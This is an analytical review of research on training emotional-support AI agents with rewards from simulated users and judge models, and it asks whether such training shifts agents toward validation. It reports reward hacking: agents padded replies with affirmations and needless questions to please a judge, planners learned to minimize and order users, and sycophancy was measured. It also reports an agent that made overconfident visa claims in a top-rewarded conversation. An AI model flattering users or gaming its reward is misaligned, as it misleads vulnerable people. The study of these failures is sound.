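They trained two versions with GRPO and two with PPO, which learns to estimate how much reward to expect from each point in a conversation. With each algorithm, one version had to write private reasoning before every reply and the other replied directly. On the test scenarios, the average final emotion score rose from 13.3 before training to 79.2 for the best version, PPO with reasoning, and to between 61.7 and 72.0 for the other three.

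In the version trained using PPO with reasoning, the frequency of deep empathy rose from 0.8 to 6.53, and praise also rose markedly. In the version trained using PPO without reasoning, deep empathy ended at only 2.1. Advice stayed below 1.1 in all four versions, and problem analysis also stayed low.

These figures are probably average counts per dialogue. If so, part of the rise may come from longer conversations, which give the agent more turns in which to empathize. The simulated user leaves when the emotion score reaches zero, and 76% of the untrained model's test conversations ended with a score below 10, compared with 9% for the best version. The best version's replies also grew longer late in training. But longer conversations and replies would also leave more room for advice, and the figure for advice never exceeded 1.1.

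By the end of training, advice made up at most 14% of advice and deep empathy combined. At the start, its share could have been as high as 58%, or far lower if the untrained model also seldom gave advice. In that case, training could have reduced the share only slightly.

A separate measure of style suggests a larger change. Wang and colleagues placed each version of the model on a scale from −5 (focused on solutions) to +5 (focused on empathy). The untrained model started at about −4.5 (or −3.3, since the paper gives two starting coordinates and is unclear about their order). The models trained with reasoning reached +4.08 under PPO and +3.92 under GRPO.

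The score is less objective than a count, so it is weaker evidence that the agent stopped solving problems and started sympathizing. A language model sets it after reading the agent's strategy shares and a summary of why its conversations went well or badly, with no formula connecting these to the final number. The score therefore partly repeats the strategy counts, and it may also reflect layout. Wang and colleagues describe PPO with reasoning as moving from bullet-pointed replies to something more like free-flowing coaching, and a bulleted list probably looks focused on solutions regardless of its content.

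Wang and colleagues' published counts leave out questions, although the labelling prompt behind the style score has a category for them, with five kinds. One kind is meant to make users think for themselves, as in "If she did not quarrel with you that day, how would you view her?" Asking the user who fell out with Maya a question like that would come close to a gentle challenge. Without counts of questions, it is unclear whether RLVER's agents came to ask fewer of them.

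### Half the simulated users wanted more than comfort

Each simulated user had a hidden wish for the conversation, which it could not state outright.

| What the simulated user wanted | Training scenarios |
|---|---|
| Agreement that the user was not at fault | 66 |
| Deep empathy, beyond simple comfort | 64 |
| Attentive listening | 63 |
| Sincere praise for specific actions | 57 |
| Guidance toward self-reflection | 66 |
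| Critical analysis of the underlying problems | 66 |
| An analysis of why other people acted as they did | 60 |
| Advice that would really help | 58 |

The first four wishes call mainly for validation. The other four, which cover 250 of the 500 practice scenarios, call for analysis, advice or help with self-reflection. The simulated user's emotion score is supposed to rise when a reply fits the hidden wish, so an agent should have had good reason to analyse or advise in those 250 scenarios. The low counts for both are therefore surprising.

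The default simulated user may have been easy to please. Wang and colleagues describe it as receptive and say that it may respond well to general encouragement that doesn't address its goal. The message about Maya could come from a user who wants to hear that Maya was unfair, or from one who wants help seeing their own part in the quarrel. Sympathy would please the first user and might cheer up the second, so an agent that validates everyone can do fairly well without finding out what the user wants.

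The labels could also lead to an undercount of the agents' analysis. If an agent worked out that a user was really afraid of being a burden, the annotator could record this as deep empathy, though a counsellor might call it insight. Only 58 of the simulated users wanted advice, so it would have been a poor fit in most conversations. The published counts pool all eight kinds of user, so they don't show whether the agents advised the users who wanted advice.

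The agents' instructions also encouraged comforting replies. Wang and colleagues told the model that it was chatting with a friend, that it was good at making this friend feel better, and that its goal was to improve the friend's mood or bring the two of them closer. These instructions were in place from the first step of training, so they can't explain the change by themselves. But they probably affected which replies the model tried, and therefore which ones training could reinforce. In Chi and colleagues' tests, a friend-style prompt alone made GPT-5.6 more soothing, so the same reward might change an agent's behaviour differently if its prompt told it to act as a counsellor.

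The prompts also complicate the comparison between the versions with and without reasoning. Only the versions without reasoning had instructions to keep their replies brief. A short reply has less room for empathy, so brevity may explain some of the gap between 6.53 and 2.1.

### Rare advice can still improve

For each strategy, Wang and colleagues also averaged the change in the user's emotion score over the turns that used it. A single reply can move the score by at most 10 points in either direction. Early in training, the score fell by an average of about 4 points on turns with advice, and it also fell with nearly all the other strategies, including the empathetic ones. By the end of training, the score rose on average on turns with advice from the agent trained using PPO with reasoning. Wang and colleagues conclude that this agent had learned when and how to advise.

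This may be right, but the calculation can't separate the effects of strategies used in the same reply. Suppose the agent writes, "That must have hurt. Maybe text her tonight?" and the score rises by 4. Empathy and advice each get credit for 4 points, even if empathy caused the whole rise. As deep empathy became more common, more of the advice would have appeared alongside it, so the average credit for advice would have risen even if the advice itself hadn't changed.

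Better evidence comes from a language model that graded the agents from 1 to 5 on five abilities. All four versions improved on all five, including the ability to craft solutions. PPO without reasoning scored highest for solutions (3.77), while PPO with reasoning stood out for empathic depth (3.56) and insight into the user's core problem (3.44). These two agents developed different strengths even though they had the same starting model and reward.

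An agent could earn a better grade for solutions without giving advice more often. It gets a 3 for one specific step that ignores the user's situation, and a 4 for support that suits the user's state, even if that is only suggesting a cup of tea. The description of the top grade includes gracefully dropping advice when the user doesn't need it.

Wang and colleagues print a conversation with each of the two PPO versions. The user's boss has dismissed an idea in a meeting, and the user secretly wants praise and to feel firmly supported. The version with reasoning sympathizes first. When the user asks how to turn things around, it suggests talking to the boss, raising the idea again with better framing, or taking time to rethink. It then praises the user for showing leadership. The version without reasoning soon proposes going over the idea in a document that evening, and keeps returning to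 the document after the user says it would feel better to hear that someone believes in them.

Neither agent asks what the idea was in its first four replies, so neither can tell whether the boss was being fair in saying it lacked depth. These two conversations were hand-picked and may not be typical, but they show how an agent can move from sympathy to suggestions without finding out much in between.

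The results also depend on how demanding the simulated user is. Wang and colleagues trained additional PPO agents with a more reserved user, who rewarded only replies that addressed the user's hidden wish. The agent with reasoning gained in insight and empathic depth but became worse at crafting solutions, even though general encouragement now earned no reward. The agent without reasoning hardly improved at anything. Wang and colleagues suspect that most practice conversations ended before suggestions would have been welcome. If so, the agent had few chances to learn how to make them.

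### More affirmation and fewer questions under a reward for plans

A reward for relief alone can't show whether adding a practical goal would protect questions and suggestions. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition*, trained an agent on both. At the end of a conversation, a judge model gives one grade from 0 to 4 for emotional improvement, *E*, and another from 0 to 4 for the feasibility of the user's plan of action, *A*. The reward is

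G = (E + A) / 8,

so relief and planning count equally. The plan grade depends on what the user says. If the agent suggests texting Maya and the user ignores it, the suggestion earns nothing. "Maybe I should" would probably earn 1, a definite intention to text an apology 3, and a plan to text tonight and go round on Saturday if there is no reply 4.

The agent, a version of Qwen3-14B, chooses one of ESConv's eight strategies before writing each message. Ma and colleagues first trained it to imitate an equal mix of human conversations and conversations written by GPT-5.5. They then trained it with rewards, using a method they call CSTPO, without a KL penalty. The comparison is between the agent before and after reward training.

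The "soften" group, one of the label groups used to compare strategies across tasks, combines affirmation and reassurance, reflection of feelings, and self-disclosure. Its share rose from 43.2% to 54.4% after the reward training. The same labels make up 33.3% of the human supporters' utterances in ESConv, so the agent had a fairly soft style even before that training.

The published changes are enough to work out roughly what happened to the remaining labels, because changes in shares must add up to zero.

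| Strategy | Change in share (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Affirmation and reassurance | +9.5 |
| Reflection of feelings and self-disclosure, combined | +1.7 |
| Questions | −6.0 |
| Suggestions, information and restatement, combined | +2.0 |
| Others | −7.2 |

Most of the shift toward comforting replies therefore came from affirmation and reassurance, while reflection and self-disclosure combined changed little. Questions became less common, as feared. Suggestions, information and restatement together became slightly more common. Suggestions alone could still have fallen if the other two rose by more, but the agents did not generally move away from problem-solving.

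The grade for emotional improvement barely changed, from 2.292 to 2.313, while the grade for plan feasibility rose from 2.364 to 2.679 and accounted for about 94% of the gain in total reward. If affirmation had become more common because it made users feel better, the emotional grade should have risen more. Affirmation may have kept the user's mood steady while the agent worked toward a plan, or a user who hears "That's a great idea" may be more likely to commit to it. The study doesn't test either explanation.

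Better wording may also account for some of the gain. CSTPO gives separate credit for choosing a strategy and for carrying it out. From the same point in a conversation, it tries two strategies with two wordings of each, then continues all four versions to the end. The agent can learn that one suggestion works better than another without learning to suggest more often, which is one way plans can improve while the share of suggestions hardly changes.

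The design of the simulated user is a plausible cause of the fall in questions. The simulation treats each of the agent's messages as an attempt to influence, a request for information or a social gesture, and only attempts to influence can change the user's beliefs, desires or intentions. A question can improve a later suggestion, but it can't by itself bring the simulated user closer to a plan, whereas real people sometimes change their minds while answering one. Time pressure is an unlikely cause, because conversations could run to 30 turns and the reward had no discount for delay or penalty for extra turns.

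The same design gives pure comfort no obvious advantage. After a question or an attempt to influence, the simulated user's mood moves 40% of the way to its newly calculated value, but after a social gesture it moves only 25%. If the mood is at −0.6 and the new value is +0.2, a question would bring it to −0.28 and a social gesture to −0.40. However, the simulator classifies the agent's wording and ignores its strategy label. The agent might label "You've been a good friend to her, so an honest apology will mean a lot" as affirmation, while the simulator classifies it as an attempt to influence. Such affirmation could both reassure the user and move the plan along.

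As in KokoroChat, a smaller share of questions needn't mean fewer questions in each conversation. In one published conversation, a new graduate is angry with parents who want their child to become a doctor. The agent asks three questions, spends five turns giving information about working abroad, and ends with two turns of affirmation. Without the affirmation, the same three questions would have made up a larger share.

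That conversation earned the maximum reward, even though the agent told the user, who is in the United States, that they qualified for a British visa scheme. The user went off happily to look into it. Ma and colleagues call the agent's claims about eligibility overconfident and note that the top grade reflects emotional and practical progress, not factual reliability.

Results on two other tasks make it less likely that CSTPO makes agents more affirming whatever the task. Ma and colleagues also trained agents to ask for charitable donations and to bargain over prices. In the bargaining agent, social remarks fell by 5.6 points, while requests for information and statements of fact together rose from 14.2% to 19.8%. In the donation agent, direct requests to donate rose by 6.0 points. The training method reinforces whatever helps with the task, and more affirmation seems to have helped with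 emotional support, given this simulated user and judge.

Five graduate students also compared the support agent's conversations with those of three systems built on GPT-5.5, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained agent for comforting in all three comparisons. They also preferred it for identifying the user's problem, even though reward training had cut its share of questions. For suggestions, they preferred one of the three systems to the agent and found no clear difference between the agent and the other two. The comparisons didn't include the agent as it was before reward training, so they can't show how that training changed its advice or its understanding of the problem.

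### Different training, different habits

Agents can also end up with quite different habits after starting from the same model. MICA rewards each reply for bringing the user closer to feeling fully supported, and it measures that distance across three kinds of need: cognitive (understanding the situation), affective (having one's feelings recognized) and proactive (feeling able to move forward). If *x*, *y* and *z* are the unmet amounts of each, the distance is

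φ = √(x² + y² + z²).

This formula gives the largest reward for reducing the largest remaining need. Suppose the user who fell out with Maya starts with 3 units of cognitive need, 4 of affective need and no proactive need, for a distance of 5. Meeting one unit of affective need adds 0.76 to the reward, while meeting one unit of cognitive need adds 0.53. Once the affective need has fallen to 2, meeting another unit of it adds only 0.44, while meeting a unit of cognitive need adds 0.78. In theory, an agent should therefore keep changing its approach as the conversation goes on. Zhang and colleagues found that training improved how well replies matched all three kinds of need at every model size they tried.

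*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* uses an automatic tagger to label the ten tactics in replies from MICA, RLVER and the study's own agents, all trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Paraphrasing dominated MICA's replies, whatever emotion the user was feeling. RLVER used a wider range of tactics, especially advice, validation and offers of assistance, and varied them more with the user's emotion.

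The ten-tactic list counts both naming feelings and restating facts as paraphrasing, which may make MICA's result less surprising. "She hung up, and you felt abandoned" does both, so it might reduce the cognitive and the affective need together. MICA's paraphrasing could therefore be mostly reflecting the user's feelings or mostly repeating what the user said.

RLVER's result is harder to reconcile with the counts from its own training, where advice was rare. The two sets of figures come from different simulated users and different lists of tactics. The ten-tactic tagger labels advice sentence by sentence, while Wang and colleagues' label covers only advice specific to the client's situation, so general tips might count in one study and not in the other. Advice could also be prominent compared with MICA and still be much less common than empathy. In any case, the original learning curves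 don't show that a reward for the user's final mood produces an agent that never advises.

This comparison doesn't include Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before training, so it can't show in which direction training changed either agent's behavior. Both agents started from that model, so the difference between them must come from how their developers trained and prompted them. Their rewards, practice scenarios and methods of assigning credit all differ, and any of these could have produced MICA's paraphrasing.

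By contrast, the Affective Flow model's judge grades the agent's replies rather than the user's mood. The suitability of the strategy counts for 40% of the grade, and empathy, information and naturalness count for 20% each. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* reports that the trained agent's strategy matched the labelled one in 65.1% of cases on ESConv, compared with 58.4% for GPT-4o and 61.2% for Claude 3.5.

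The agent's macro-F1, which weights all eight strategies equally, was 63.6%, close to its overall accuracy. The gap would usually be larger if the agent did well only on the most common strategies. But an agent that never used one of the eight could in principle still reach 87.5%, so a score of 63.6% can't rule out the loss of a strategy. Both scores measure agreement with human choices, so they also don't show whether the agent's errors lean toward validation.

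### What rose and what fell

The third premise of the worry is that training shifts the mix toward validation and away from everything else. There is good evidence that agents validate more and some evidence that they ask fewer questions. There is little evidence that they do less problem-solving, which may have changed more in quality than in quantity. No evidence shows whether they challenge users more or less often.

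| Comparison | More common | Less common | Little change | Not counted separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVER, before and after training | Praise and deep empathy | Some strategies late in training, in the versions without reasoning | Advice and problem analysis, both low throughout | Questions, challenge |
| CSTPO, before and after reward training | Affirmation and reassurance | Questions, others | Suggestions, information and restatement, as a group | Challenge |
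| MICA compared with RLVER, both after training | Paraphrasing | Advice, validation and assistance | Not applicable | Change since before training, challenge |

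## How the simulated user and the judge decide which strategy wins

An agent that affirms more after training may have learned what relieves people, or only what raises one simulated user's score. Researchers need separate evidence that the agent's mix of strategies narrows, that it narrows toward validation, and that it narrows toward whatever helps people. An agent could instead end up making suggestions nearly all the time, or validating in a way that real users find empty.

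### Four planners with narrower mixes

The best evidence on narrowing comes from Huang and colleagues, who tested four planners on emotional support, price negotiation and requests for charitable donations. PPDPP and TRIP learn from rewards in simulated conversations, and TRIP also uses a language model to guess the user's state of mind and next move. GDPZero searches possible continuations before each reply and has no training of its own. DPDP uses a learned planner for routine moments and a search for unfamiliar ones.

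The table shows their results for emotional support with three language models. Preference bias rises when a planner's errors are skewed towards particular strategies, and entropy falls when the planner relies mostly on a few strategies.

| Who chose the strategy | GPT-4.1, bias | GPT-4.1, entropy | LLaMA-3-70B, bias | LLaMA-3-70B, entropy | Qwen-32B, bias | Qwen-32B, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
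| Language model alone | 1.38 | 1.32 | 1.54 | 1.85 | 0.73 | 2.13 |
| PPDPP | 1.61 | 1.28 | 1.95 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| TRIP | 1.80 | 1.20 | 2.16 | 0.87 | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| GDPZero | 1.20 | 0.61 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 0.58 | 1.87 |
| DPDP | 1.32 | 1.04 | 1.38 | 1.65 | 0.55 | 1.89 |

All four planners used a narrower mix of strategies than the language model alone, whichever model they used, but the size of the drop varied a lot. PPDPP's entropy was only slightly lower than the model's own with GPT-4.1 (1.28 against 1.32), but much lower with LLaMA-3-70B (0.74 against 1.85). If these figures are in bits, the LLaMA drop is equivalent to going from between three and four equally common strategies to fewer than two.

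Preference bias follows a different pattern. It was higher for PPDPP and TRIP with every model, and lower for GDPZero and DPDP with every model. Huang and colleagues suggest that a search considers a wider range of strategies at each decision, while a learned planner stores its preferences in its parameters. (TRIP's figures in this comparison are the ones they list elsewhere for training with varied personas. Without personas its bias was 1.57, 2.00 and 1.14, which is still above the language model alone.)

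The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward training, because the baseline is a language model choosing strategies without a planner, and PPDPP learns by imitation before it receives any reward. Some of its narrowing could come from the imitation. GDPZero also had the narrowest mix of all with GPT-4.1, although it never trains on a reward, so searching for replies that get good responses from a simulated user may be enough to narrow the mix.

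A model can use a wide mix of strategies and still choose them poorly. When the language model reasoned about its options before choosing, the entropy of its strategy choices rose in all three model families, but with Qwen-32B its preference bias more than doubled, from 0.73 to 1.68.

### Changing the simulated user changes the mix

In these experiments, one language model speaks for the supporter, one plays the help-seeker and one judges progress. Huang and colleagues tested every assignment of GPT-4.1, LLaMA-3-70B and Qwen-32B to these roles, 27 per planner for each task. They compared the strategy mixes on a scale from 0 (no strategy in common) to 1 (identical).

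On emotional support, changing only the simulated user lowered the similarity to between 0.1 and 0.3, while changing the supporter's model typically left it between 0.5 and 0.7. A planner would have to change its mix of strategies almost completely to score as low as 0.3. For example, if it validated in 95% of turns and suggested in 5% with one simulated user, then did the reverse with another, the similarity would be 0.29.

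Part of this difference could be appropriate, since a user who says little may need more questions, and the replacement model presumably also played the help-seeker in the conversations where Huang and colleagues counted strategies. But finished models don't always behave so differently when the simulated user changes. *FIGS* (2026) measured sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, with several simulated users. The rate ranged from 38% to 42% for DeepSeek, 67% to 72% for Gemini, and 57% to 64% for GLM.

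Sycophancy is only one behavior, so stable rates don't prove that a whole strategy mix would be stable. But the two results are consistent if the simulated user matters mainly while a planner is learning from it or searching for replies that suit it. If so, much of the change in Huang and colleagues' planners comes from optimizing for one particular simulated user.

The study's results on the judge are harder to interpret. When only the judge changes, the reported similarity is 0.8 for emotional support and 0.4 for persuasion, which would mean that the judge matters least for emotional support. But the study also states that judges agree more about persuasion, because a donation is a clear outcome, and that the choice of judge has a significant effect in emotional support. The figures and the explanation can't both be right, so the study leaves the judge's influence uncertain.

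Their test of personas has a similar problem. Other researchers had proposed varying the simulated user's personality to make planners less one-sided, and Huang and colleagues tried this with a range of personalities and decision-making styles. Preference bias was 0.05 to 0.97 higher with personas in all twelve emotional-support comparisons, and they conclude that personas often make it worse. But in the note to their table, they report no statistically significant difference. Increases in all twelve would be very unlikely by chance if the comparisons were independent, but they share planners and language models. The personas clearly didn't remove the bias, but it is unsettled whether they increased it.

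### Planners that learned to minimize and give orders

Entropy and preference bias don't show which strategies took over, and Huang and colleagues don't report this for the ordinary strategies. PPDPP's earlier results are weak evidence that a planner like PPDPP might narrow toward problem-solving. The method that beat it on comforting but not on suggestions mostly recommended empathetic strategies, according to Deng and colleagues.

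Huang and colleagues' last experiment gives stronger evidence that a narrower mix of strategies needn't favour validation. They gave two planners four inappropriate strategies alongside the usual ones and followed them through ten rounds of training with GPT-4.1. The planners chose the inappropriate strategies increasingly often, particularly minimizing and directing, and the planners' success rates rose. A session counted as a success if, by the end, the help-seeker reported feeling better or said the problem was resolved.

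A minimizing supporter might tell the user who fell out with Maya, "It's only a row, and people fall out all the time." A directing supporter might write, "Text her an apology tonight." Here a reward for relief favoured brushing the problem aside and telling the user what to do, although the usual worry is that such a reward makes an agent too gentle. Training with a simulated user who cheers up after such replies could make an agent listen less without making it more soothing.

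The evidence comes from only two planners and one language model, and success could have risen partly because the planners improved in other ways. Huang and colleagues report, though, that planners using directing and minimization tended to succeed more often than planners restricted to appropriate strategies. In a check on 100 samples, replies matched the instructed strategy about 81% of the time, so some of the counted choices would have produced replies milder than the labeled strategy.

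Minimizing can also be hard to distinguish from reassurance. "You'll both have forgotten this by Friday" could be either, depending on whether it dismisses the user's hurt or offers hope. The growth of minimizing is therefore ambiguous evidence against a shift toward comfort. The growth of directing is much clearer evidence, because ordering the user to text Maya doesn't validate anything.

### Simulated clients reach solutions sooner

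A simulated user might reward orders partly because it is unusually ready to talk about solutions. Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht (2026), in *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training*, compared 64 chats in which students counselled other students playing clients with 74 in which the language model Mixtral 8x7B played the client. Both sets used the same case studies, and a trained classifier labelled every sentence.

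| Share of that speaker's sentences | Human playing the client | Simulated client |
|---|---|---|
| Client explores or clarifies the problem | 59.1% | 45.5% |
| Client talks about help or problem-solving | 10.7% | 17.6% |
| Counsellor clarifies facts | 26.1% | 36.4% |
| Counsellor steers the conversation | 23.2% | 12.2% |
| Counsellor offers help or problem-solving | 17.6% | 18.6% |

Rudolph and colleagues think the simulated clients moved to solutions sooner because they readily disclosed the problem described in their instructions. That would make questions less valuable during reward training. A simulated user might mention having shouted at Maya without being asked how the call ended. An agent trained on such users would learn that it can make a suggestion that fits without asking much first.

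The counsellors' own behaviour complicates this account. They spent a larger share of their sentences clarifying facts with the simulated clients, although they asked human clients more detailed follow-up questions about what they had already tried. They offered help about equally often in both settings, so the clients' readiness to discuss solutions didn't lead these novice counsellors to offer more. But unlike a support agent, the counsellors were not learning from a reward that rises with the client's mood.

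Mixtral is now an old model, and the human clients were acting. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference using seven language models and two ways of instructing them to play depressed patients. Most simulated patients stopped going over the problem and began to reflect or change by about the third turn, while more than 40% of the human speakers stayed at the problem stage for all of the first 16 turns. The simulated patients also became positive sooner, sending more positive messages by the fourth turn. The humans' mood varied more and was often neutral.

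Twenty mental health professionals also compared samples of these conversations and described the less realistic patients as too articulate and too quick to propose coping strategies. The simulated patients recovered faster even than the humans in the comparison, who were only pretending to be depressed or chatting for pay. Because of this, the human conversations don't show exactly how people in treatment would behave.

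The reward is less informative when the simulated user recovers quickly. If the user who fell out with Maya feels better by turn four whether the agent offers sympathy, gives advice or asks a question, their mood is a poor measure of which reply helped. If the simulated user also responds slightly more warmly to praise, that could decide what the agent learns, because some training algorithms magnify small differences in reward.

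Hoang and colleagues also found that how they set up the simulated patient mattered more than the language model's size. Some smaller models were closer to the human conversations than larger ones. Using a newer, more capable model therefore may not make the simulated user's reactions more human.

### Agreeable users and difficult users

Simulated users also agree too readily. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared people's conversations with simulated ones and found that simulated users were more sycophantic than the models they talked to, while people were less so. Simulated users were highly sycophantic from their first reply to the model and became more so as the conversation continued.

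In conversations with people, when one side was more sycophantic, the other tended to be more sycophantic in the next turn. In simulated conversations, the model became less sycophantic after the simulated user became more so. So a real user and an agent might talk each other into the view that Maya was entirely to blame, and developers who only watched simulated conversations could miss this.

Less cooperative simulated users reveal problems that don't show up with agreeable ones, and they affect some strategies more than others. *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* describes a simulated help-seeker trained on 8,868 Reddit conversations, with adjustable traits such as resistance to advice and willingness to disclose. Two graduate students in clinical psychology rated 60 conversations on scales from 1 to 5. With this help-seeker, support models scored 0.90 points lower for comforting,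 1.58 lower for suggestions and 1.92 lower for informativeness than with a more cooperative one.

If those differences hold more widely, testing with a cooperative simulated user overestimates the benefit of advice more than the benefit of comfort. Training on such a user could then favour suggestions over validation, the opposite of the usual worry. This is an inference from how already trained models performed, since the study didn't train supporters on the two kinds of help-seeker and compare what they learned.

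Difficult users don't always need more questions, either. Two failures were common in the same study's low-scoring conversations. With resistant users, models kept apologizing but offered little empathy or practical help. With users who said little, they kept probing in the same way when they should have tried validation or reflection. An agent that never asked fewer questions could therefore do badly with someone who answers "Not sure" every time.

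*When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) began with experienced counsellors instead of Reddit posts. Eight counsellors with doctoral-level training in psychology played difficult help-seekers in conversations with Chinese support systems. In interviews afterwards, they complained that the systems often offered brief empathy and then advice, without exploring the problem. They also said that systems repeated validation and took the help-seeker's side too strongly. More validation and more advice can evidently occur together, leaving less exploration.

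Yang and colleagues used these observations to build a difficult simulated user, and tested 17 systems with it. GPT-5.4 did best overall, but a judge model scored it only 1.5 out of 5 for improving the difficult user's mood, down from about 4.9 with an ordinary simulated user. GPT-5.4 also scored only 2.0 for guiding the user to explore the problem, compared with 3.5 for giving support without taking sides too strongly.

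Some of the fall in mood scores comes from the design of the simulated user. At each turn, the difficult user has a 30% chance of becoming more negative or resistant, whatever the agent has said. Over ten turns, the chance of at least one setback is 97%. The low mood scores therefore don't mean that the systems' replies upset the user, and a reward based on this user's mood would sometimes penalize a good reply because of a random setback. Over many conversations, these penalties should fall about equally on all strategies, but they would slow learning.

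### RLVER with hostile simulated users

RLVER's agents learned from simulated users who were mostly cooperative, although Wang and colleagues also tried a more reserved version. *Can You Break RLVER?* (Deeraj S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested the trained agents on simulated users who behave much worse, following six patterns that include manipulating the agent, escalating the conflict and pressing for unconditional validation. The scoring penalizes formulaic replies, so an agent shouldn't be able to do well by repeating stock phrases of comfort.

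The evaluation covered 480 conversations across all conditions. The agent trained using PPO with reasoning scored 0.963, against 0.761 for an untrained model of the same size. None of its conversations collapsed, and its detection of users' hidden intentions was 47% higher. These results are evidence that RLVER's gains don't depend on the user being pleasant and that the agent learned more than how to flatter.

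Deeraj S K and colleagues also measured how well the agents tracked the user's emotional state, and the trained agent did no better than the untrained one (p = 0.650). It might have learned replies that improve a simulated user's mood in most situations, without getting better at recognizing what the user feels. It might also recognize more than its output shows, since the measure covers only tracking that an observer can see.

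The results don't establish that the agent would resist a real user who demanded agreement. Deeraj S K and colleagues limit their interpretation to this family of simulated users and don't claim that the agent is ready for clinical use. A high final score also doesn't show which strategy produced it. If the user insists that Maya was entirely in the wrong, the agent might gently disagree, ask about the call, or warmly avoid the subject.

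### What judge models reward

Some rewards depend on a judge model, either alongside the simulated user's mood or instead of it. Judge models can agree quite closely with trained experts. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), experts, crowdworkers and language models rated 200 text conversations. The median weighted kappa for agreement with experts was 0.60 for the language models and 0.20 for the crowdworkers.

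However, the study found some evidence that crowdworkers' ratings were closer than experts' to the empathy support-seekers perceived. A judge whose scores match experts' ratings might therefore give a low score to a reply that the user would have found comforting. Developers may want this when the reply takes the user's side too eagerly, but then the score no longer measures relief.

An agent can also learn to exploit a judge, which can increase questioning as well as validation. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports that dialogue models trained with a small judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, learned to write very long replies, repeat affirmations and ask superfluous clarifying questions. A count of strategies would have shown plenty of questioning, even though many of the questions served no purpose in the conversation.

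The researchers tried filters and a reward based on length, but the models learned other tricks. None of the tricks worked as well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that the researchers hadn't used in training. A second judge can therefore help show whether an agent's replies have improved or only suit the judge used in training.

The form of the judge's score also matters, so two agents whose judges have similar standards could still learn different habits. In a test on empathetic dialogue, *Echo-N1* (2025) found that a reward model giving a single continuous score led to severe reward hacking, in which the agent raised its score without getting better at the task. Training was more stable when the reward model compared replies with a reference answer and gave a yes-or-no verdict.

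### Whether the gains carry over to people

The most direct test of whether an agent has learned to please its simulated user is to change only that user and try the resulting agents on people. Suh, Raj and colleagues did this for general-purpose chat in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). They trained copies of a small Qwen model with the same judges and scoring rules. One copy was trained with a language model told to play a user, and another with a model that had learned from real users' messages to chatbots.

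In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing model won 51% of comparisons with the untrained assistant. The training therefore had no detectable benefit, even though the assistant earned higher rewards in its practice conversations. The assistant trained with the model of real users' messages won 58% of comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57% of those with the other trained assistant.

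Suh and colleagues also tested ways of improving the role-playing user. On an automatic benchmark, the assistant trained with the simplest version beat the untrained assistant 55% of the time. Varied personas raised this to 61%, while training with the model of real users' messages instead raised it to 68%. A larger role-playing model brought no clear improvement. Personas thus made the assistant better here, although they didn't reduce preference bias in Huang and colleagues' planners. Both results can be true because an assistant may give better answers while still relying too heavily on a few strategies.

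Variation in what the simulated user says may matter more than the personality written for it. *LOGIGEN* (2026) compared agents trained with simulated users whose wording was either highly predictable or more random. The agent with the predictable user earned higher rewards in training. As training continued, its performance remained stable with that user but rose and then fell when GPT-4.1 played the user, so a developer who tested only with the original user would have missed the decline.

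That study concerned practical tasks, and Suh and colleagues rewarded the quality of answers, so neither shows how much of a support agent's improvement would disappear with real users. But RLVER's simulated users are also language models. The agent's increase in deep empathy could reflect what these models respond well to as much as what people need, even if the agent performs well with several kinds of simulated user.

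There is much less evidence from people for emotional support. In Hong and colleagues' small test, more practical help was associated with more relief, and the agent that mostly empathized had been trained on conversations with both sides written by a language model.

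## Whether less questioning, challenge and advice leaves people worse off

Agents trained to relieve distress validate more, and at least one asks proportionally fewer questions. Testing whether this harms people requires varying how a listener responds and then checking on the person after the conversation, when any benefit of an awkward question or a good suggestion would appear. Psychologists ran such experiments with human listeners long before there were chatbots to test, and several groups have since run them with chatbots that agree with the user, stay neutral or push back.

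### Comfort and recovery after an upsetting film

The psychologist Bernard Rimé distinguishes two responses to someone who shares a bad experience. A socio-affective response offers comfort, understanding and validation. A cognitive response helps the person see the event differently. In Rimé's model, an event keeps upsetting people because it blocked a goal or contradicted a belief about the world, or because they still interpret it exactly as they did at the time. Comfort changes none of these, so under the model it brings closeness and a few hours' relief, but recovery depends on cognitive responses.

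Nils and Rimé (2012), in *Beyond the Myth of Venting*, tested the model with 89 psychology students, who each brought a friend, partner or sibling. This companion watched a video about child prostitution, cruelty to animals and the Nazi concentration camps. The student, who hadn't seen it, then talked with the companion for five to ten minutes. The researchers told some students to be empathic and others to stay detached. About half of each group also had to offer a positive perspective, for example that the footage had helped bring about tougher laws on sex tourism. Two days later, 81 companions returned and watched the video again.

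| Student's instructions | Upset, right after (1–10) | Upset, two days later (1–10) | Closeness to student, right after (1–7) | Felt benefit of the talk, two days later (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathic, with a new perspective | 6.50 | 6.09 | 6.43 | 4.62 |
| Empathic only | 7.55 | 7.15 | 6.50 | 4.47 |
| Detached, with a new perspective | 5.82 | 5.30 | 6.05 | 4.23 |
| Detached only | 6.65 | 7.02 | 5.86 | 3.70 |

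A new perspective lowered upset by about 0.9 points right after the talk and by 1.4 points two days later. Empathy made companions feel closer to the student and less lonely, but it left them about 0.8 points more upset right after the talk and made no clear difference to upset two days later. Companions still tended to rate the empathic conversations as more beneficial, although this difference was not statistically significant.

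These results support the fourth premise of the worry but count against the first, that validation brings the quickest relief. A reward based on how upset the companions said they were would have trained the students to offer perspective and drop the sympathy, while one based on whether the talk had helped would have favoured sympathy, at least slightly. An agent rewarded for reducing distress may therefore learn different behaviour depending on which question the user answers.

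Companions who got both empathy and a new perspective from a student were less upset at both times than those who got empathy alone, and felt about as close to the student. Extra validation may therefore do no harm if the agent also keeps doing everything else.

The new perspective in this experiment was consoling, and nobody told the companions that they were at fault. The instructions for offering it even included telling them that their emotions were normal and legitimate, which is a form of validation. The experiment is also poor evidence about advice, because someone who watches a video about strangers has nothing to apologize for or put right.

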